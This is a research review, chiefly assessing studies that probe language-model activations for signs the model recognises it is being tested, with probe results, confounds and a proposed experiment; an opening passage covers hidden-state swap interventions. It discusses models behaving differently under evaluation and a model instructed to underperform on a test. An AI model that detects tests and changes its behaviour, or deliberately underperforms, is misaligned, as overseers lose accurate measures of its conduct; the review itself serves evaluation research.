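The researcher should write down specific predictions before making a swap. Swapping number should change "is" to "are" but leave "he" and "she" alone, while swapping gender should change the pronoun but not the verb. General damage to the hidden state can't explain both results, as in the crossed designs of memory research. The swap should also have the same effect as changing the input. Replacing "man" with "woman" in a sentence doesn't make the verb plural, so if swapping gender in the hidden state does, the swap has probably created an effect that the network doesn't normally produce.

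Writing predictions down makes it harder to ignore the ones that fail. Jiang noticed that the layers where probes succeeded depended on the task, and predicted the results for three new tasks. None of the predictions held for both the transformer and Mamba, so Jiang dropped the claim.

The new inputs should differ from the old ones in ways that shouldn't matter if the claim is true. The researcher could find the direction for number using short sentences about people, then test it on long sentences about machines. If the swap works only on sentences like those used to find the direction, it may depend on something else those sentences have in common.

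Finally, the researcher should measure what else the intervention changes. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that networks may store more features than they have dimensions, so changing one can disturb others and make the model less capable. The researcher could compare how well the altered model predicts ordinary text, answers factual questions and chooses words that don't depend on grammatical number. If it gets worse at all of these, its mistakes with verbs may be only part of a general decline in ability, and a weaker intervention might show whether verb errors appear before the other problems.

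## Judging one body of evidence on whether language models represent being tested

Developers test language models before releasing them, and the results are useful only if the models behave the same way in ordinary use. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, since some write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. Since 2025, researchers have also looked for signs of this in activations, and they claim that a direction there separates test prompts from ordinary use. They also claim that this signal changes with model size, but published results disagree on whether it gets stronger or weaker as models get larger.

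### One probe, three studies

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built the probe that several later studies copied. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a set of questions such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, each followed by either "yes" or "no" as a lettered answer. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activation at the answer that implies a test and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the activation at the other answer, the direction is

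*d* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>)

To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activations point along *d* and took the average.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as tests and half as real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random real one (0.5 for guessing). The probe scored 0.816 at layer 23 of 80, while a random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. However, the comparison favours the probe, because they chose the layer by its score on these same prompts and tried the random direction only at that layer.

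Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same 203 questions and SAD prompts on 15 models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5, in either direction, and plotted that distance against model size for all the families together. The distance rose with size, and they described the relationship as a power law. They left out the Qwen family, which did not fit the trend, and suspected that Qwen models had seen benchmark data during training.

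Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same questions and prompts on 11 models but looked for trends within each family. Manek related model size to the best AUROC and to the relative depth of the layer where it occurred (near 0 for the first layers and 1 for the last).

| Family | Billions of parameters | Best AUROC | Relative depth |
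|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.33, 0.96, 0.97, 0.56, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 0.89, 0.98, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.43 |

Manek's main claim is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. This is compatible with the power law, which concerns the signal's strength, not its location. The two studies' results on strength need not conflict either, because their main analyses have no model in common, and a signal can rise with model size across families while falling within some of them. For Qwen 2.5 the results agree, since Chaudhary and colleagues also found no steady rise with size.

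Gemma 2 is still hard to reconcile with Chaudhary and colleagues' conclusion that model family matters little. Across all 11 of Manek's models, the best AUROC correlates at about −0.55 with the logarithm of model size, whereas the correlation would be positive under the power law. But most of that negative correlation comes from the smallest Llama and the largest Gemma. Without them, it is about −0.20.

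Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied the same published method to 36 versions of open models. In the instruction-trained versions of Gemma 3, the best AUROC rose with size, from 0.68 at 1 billion parameters to 0.76 at 4 billion and 0.81 at 12 billion. In Gemma 2 it rose between 2 and 9 billion, whereas Manek had found a fall using the same method on models of the same sizes. Nayan and colleagues also found the best layer of the 9-billion model near the start of the network, while Manek had found it near the end.

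### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, asked how much these scores depend on the prompts used to build the direction. Noël wrote six introductions telling a model that it was being tested and six telling it that it was in ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. The tasks after both introductions in a pair were byte-identical. For each pair, Noël subtracted the average activations under one introduction from those under the other to get a direction, then scored it on the SAD prompts by the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 across layers.

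The table shows three of the pairs on four Qwen 2.5 models. All three use the same test introduction, which describes human supervisors watching the session, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
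| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write the first description would report that the signal grows with size, while one who wrote the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, and they ranged from −0.99 to +0.94.

Correlations over four models are fragile, and the −0.82 depends entirely on the smallest model. Even if every trend were noise, all six test introductions would produce both signs about 83 percent of the time. Noël therefore recalculated the trends on separate halves of the SAD prompts. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, so the wording has a repeatable effect on these four models. Both signs also appeared across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo 2, although 67 percent of the pairs in Qwen3 and 83 percent in OLMo 2 gave positive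 correlations. The signal may tend to grow with size in those families, but a study with one wording could easily miss that trend.

The directions also differed between pairs of introductions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Directions built from the same pair with different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

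To work out how many wordings a study needs, Noël used a formula from the theory of psychological measurement:

reliability = σ<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup> / (σ<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>mw</sub><sup>2</sup>/*k* + σ<sub>mi</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n* + σ<sub>res</sub><sup>2</sup>/*kn*)

Here *k* is the number of wordings and *n* the number of sets of test items. The term σ<sub>m</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance between models, σ<sub>mw</sub><sup>2</sup> measures how much the differences between models change with the wording, σ<sub>mi</sub><sup>2</sup> measures how much they change with the items, and σ<sub>res</sub><sup>2</sup> is the remaining variance. For the Qwen 2.5 models, reliability with one wording was 0.018, while researchers usually want 0.80. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Reliability is so low partly because these four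 models hardly differ once their scores are averaged over wordings. If they differed as much as published scores imply, about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.80.

Researchers also have to make choices that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include and whether to count blank tokens. Noël tried 12 procedures that all fit one published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation in scores, more than any other source. Such choices could explain why Manek disagrees with Nayan's group about Gemma 2.

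One of the two controls Noël added was a classifier that uses only which words a prompt contains. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the SAD prompts. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are requests from real users, so words such as "choices" and "write" are nearly enough to tell them apart. The classifier was trained on SAD labels and the probe was not, so their scores are not directly comparable, but any direction that responds to multiple-choice format will score well on these prompts.

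The other control adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. For each published question, Noël decided at random which answer to subtract from which:

*d*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>), with each *s*<sub>i</sub> either +1 or −1

A shuffled direction no longer points from "no test" to "test", but it gets the same choice of layers as the real direction. Manek's released code has two prompt formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores, so Noël tried both on four Qwen 2.5 models. The shuffled directions' scores were 70 to 116 percent as far from 0.5 as the published scores. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the shuffled scores for one model in one format, and for two other models in the other format.

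Noël's argument that wording explains the published disagreement is less convincing. Noël relies on both published correlations falling within the range that the 36 pairs produced, but that range covers nearly every possible correlation, so almost any result would have fallen within it. Manek also built directions from the same questions as Chaudhary and colleagues, so the choice of questions can't explain their disagreement. The choice of models and unrecorded details of procedure are more likely causes.

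Noël's reanalysis has not overturned the power law so far. Subtracting the score that choosing the best layer would produce by itself lowered the correlation with log size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël lacked what was needed to run the shuffled control on those 15 models. Two of the score files released with the published studies also seem to have layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which order was intended.

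### The evidence under review

Two more studies run checks that a reviewer would ask for. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell benchmark questions from user requests, then tested them on prompts whose format did not match their source. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built directions in six models from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in wording such as "a real user" versus "an AI evaluator".

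| Claim | Rival explanation | Check | Done? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direction separates test prompts from real ones | The prompts differ in words and format | Classify the same prompts by their words alone | Yes, by Noël | AUROC of 0.993, higher than any of the published directions |
| The score comes from what the direction was built to capture | Many directions do well at their best layer | Shuffle the signs and choose the layer again | For four models, by Noël | No model clearly beat the control in both prompt formats |
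| The probe detects tests | It detects benchmark format | Vary format and source separately | Partly, by Devbunova | The usual probe followed format; training on both formats mostly corrected this |
| The signal transfers to new prompts | The probe fits one dataset | Use other benchmarks and other user requests | Partly, by Heidari and colleagues | AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models, but the sets still differed in topic and style |
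| The signal's strength changes with size in a consistent direction | The trend depends on the wording | Try many wordings on the same models | In three families, by Noël | Both signs in every family |
| The best layer comes earlier in larger models | Many layers do almost equally well | Resample the items | Yes, by Noël | The best layer typically moved across 26 percent of the network, and in one case 83 percent |
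| Training taught the model the distinction | Any network would preserve the wording | Set the training conditions independently | Partly, by Heidari and colleagues | Better separation after fine-tuning; no untrained network or planted content |
| The model uses the signal | Steering disturbs something else | Compare with random directions | Partly, by Nayan and colleagues | Specific in one of two conditions |

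Devbunova's usual probe labelled 94.5 percent of user requests as tests after another model rewrote them as benchmark questions, and it labelled none of the prompts from a conversational benchmark as tests. A probe trained on both formats made few errors, labelling 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests and 100 percent of the benchmark prompts as tests. However, all the user requests came from one collection, and the probe's training and test examples came from the same sources, so it may have learned to recognise that collection.

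Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test. This may not mean that the probes failed to transfer, because many such prompts read like something a user might type. The labels are based on where a prompt came from, but a model can respond only to what is in it. If nothing in the prompt suggests a test, we learn little about the model when a probe doesn't classify it as one. Labels based on whether people take each prompt for a test would be fairer.

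Nayan and colleagues argue that the signal does not depend on format, because adding instructions before or after the SAD prompts barely changed the probes' scores on ten Gemma models. But they left the original text in place, including its multiple-choice options, so the scores of a probe that detected only format could also have barely changed. On Devbunova's prompts, probes at the same models' best layers scored between 0.63 and 0.75. These scores are more relevant, but without scores for shuffled directions on the same prompts, we can't tell how much of the result is due to choosing the best layer.

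A comparison of training stages comes closest to an independently set condition. Heidari and colleagues probed two sizes of Olmo 3 before and after each stage of fine-tuning. The original models already separated the prompts to some extent. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, improved the separation and changed the direction, which had a cosine similarity with the original of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Later stages left the direction almost unchanged. But fine-tuning also teaches a model to handle conversations, which could improve the separation without teaching it anything about tests. A stronger check would train the distinction into a model, as Hua and colleagues did when they trained one to behave differently under test. Heidari and colleagues took their 16 pairs from that work but ran their probe only on ordinary models.

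The evidence about behaviour is also mixed. When Manek asked models directly whether each SAD prompt came from a test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen was right 47.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, although its probe had an AUROC of 0.79. Heidari and colleagues compared each prompt's probe score with how far the model's response acknowledged a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them at least one random direction gave a higher correlation. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign of test awareness, so there was little variation to predict.

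Steering results need the same caution. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on a multiple-choice test, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Adding the probe's direction recovered less than 5 percent of the loss. Amplifying a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about a fifth, so steering can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Heidari and colleagues found that steering made three of four models mention evaluation more, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. They used random directions as a control for classification and correlations, but not for steering. Because they built the direction from phrases such as "AI evaluator", adding it may simply have made the models write about evaluators.

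Nayan and colleagues did steer with random directions. They measured how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Its AUROC was 0.676 without steering. Adding the learned direction reduced it to 0.552, while adding a random one gave 0.685. Subtracting the learned direction reduced it to 0.601, but subtracting a random one had almost the same effect, reducing it to 0.608. Their statement that random controls reproduced none of the effects is therefore wrong for subtraction. Steering can also change behaviour through something other than test awareness. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a direction for test awareness may overlap with one that makes a model refuse requests.

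### The strongest claim, and what could change it

The evidence indicates that linear probes on the activations of many open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, can distinguish prompts that look like benchmarks from prompts that look like ordinary requests. Much, and possibly all, of that separation comes from wording and format. The studies do not establish that the probes detect a representation of being tested, that models use what the probes detect, or that the signal consistently strengthens or weakens as models get larger. Models may well have such a representation, since some of them write that they are being tested.

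The most informative experiment would make the same words mean a test to one model and ordinary use to another. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents about two arbitrary session codes. One copy would learn that the first code marks tests and the second marks real use, and the other would learn the reverse. Both would read the same tasks under both codes. Before looking at any probe results, the researchers would check that the training had worked by asking each copy which sessions were tests. They would then apply about ten probe directions and shuffled versions of each. The directions would have been built beforehand from the original model, using different wordings.

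If the directions track how a model represents its situation, their scores should reverse between the two copies. Wording and format could not cause that reversal, because both copies read identical text. If the copies correctly identify which sessions are tests but the scores do not reverse, the directions are probably tracking how prompts are written. If they do reverse, researchers could repeat the experiment across several sizes of one model family and measure how the signal changes with size.
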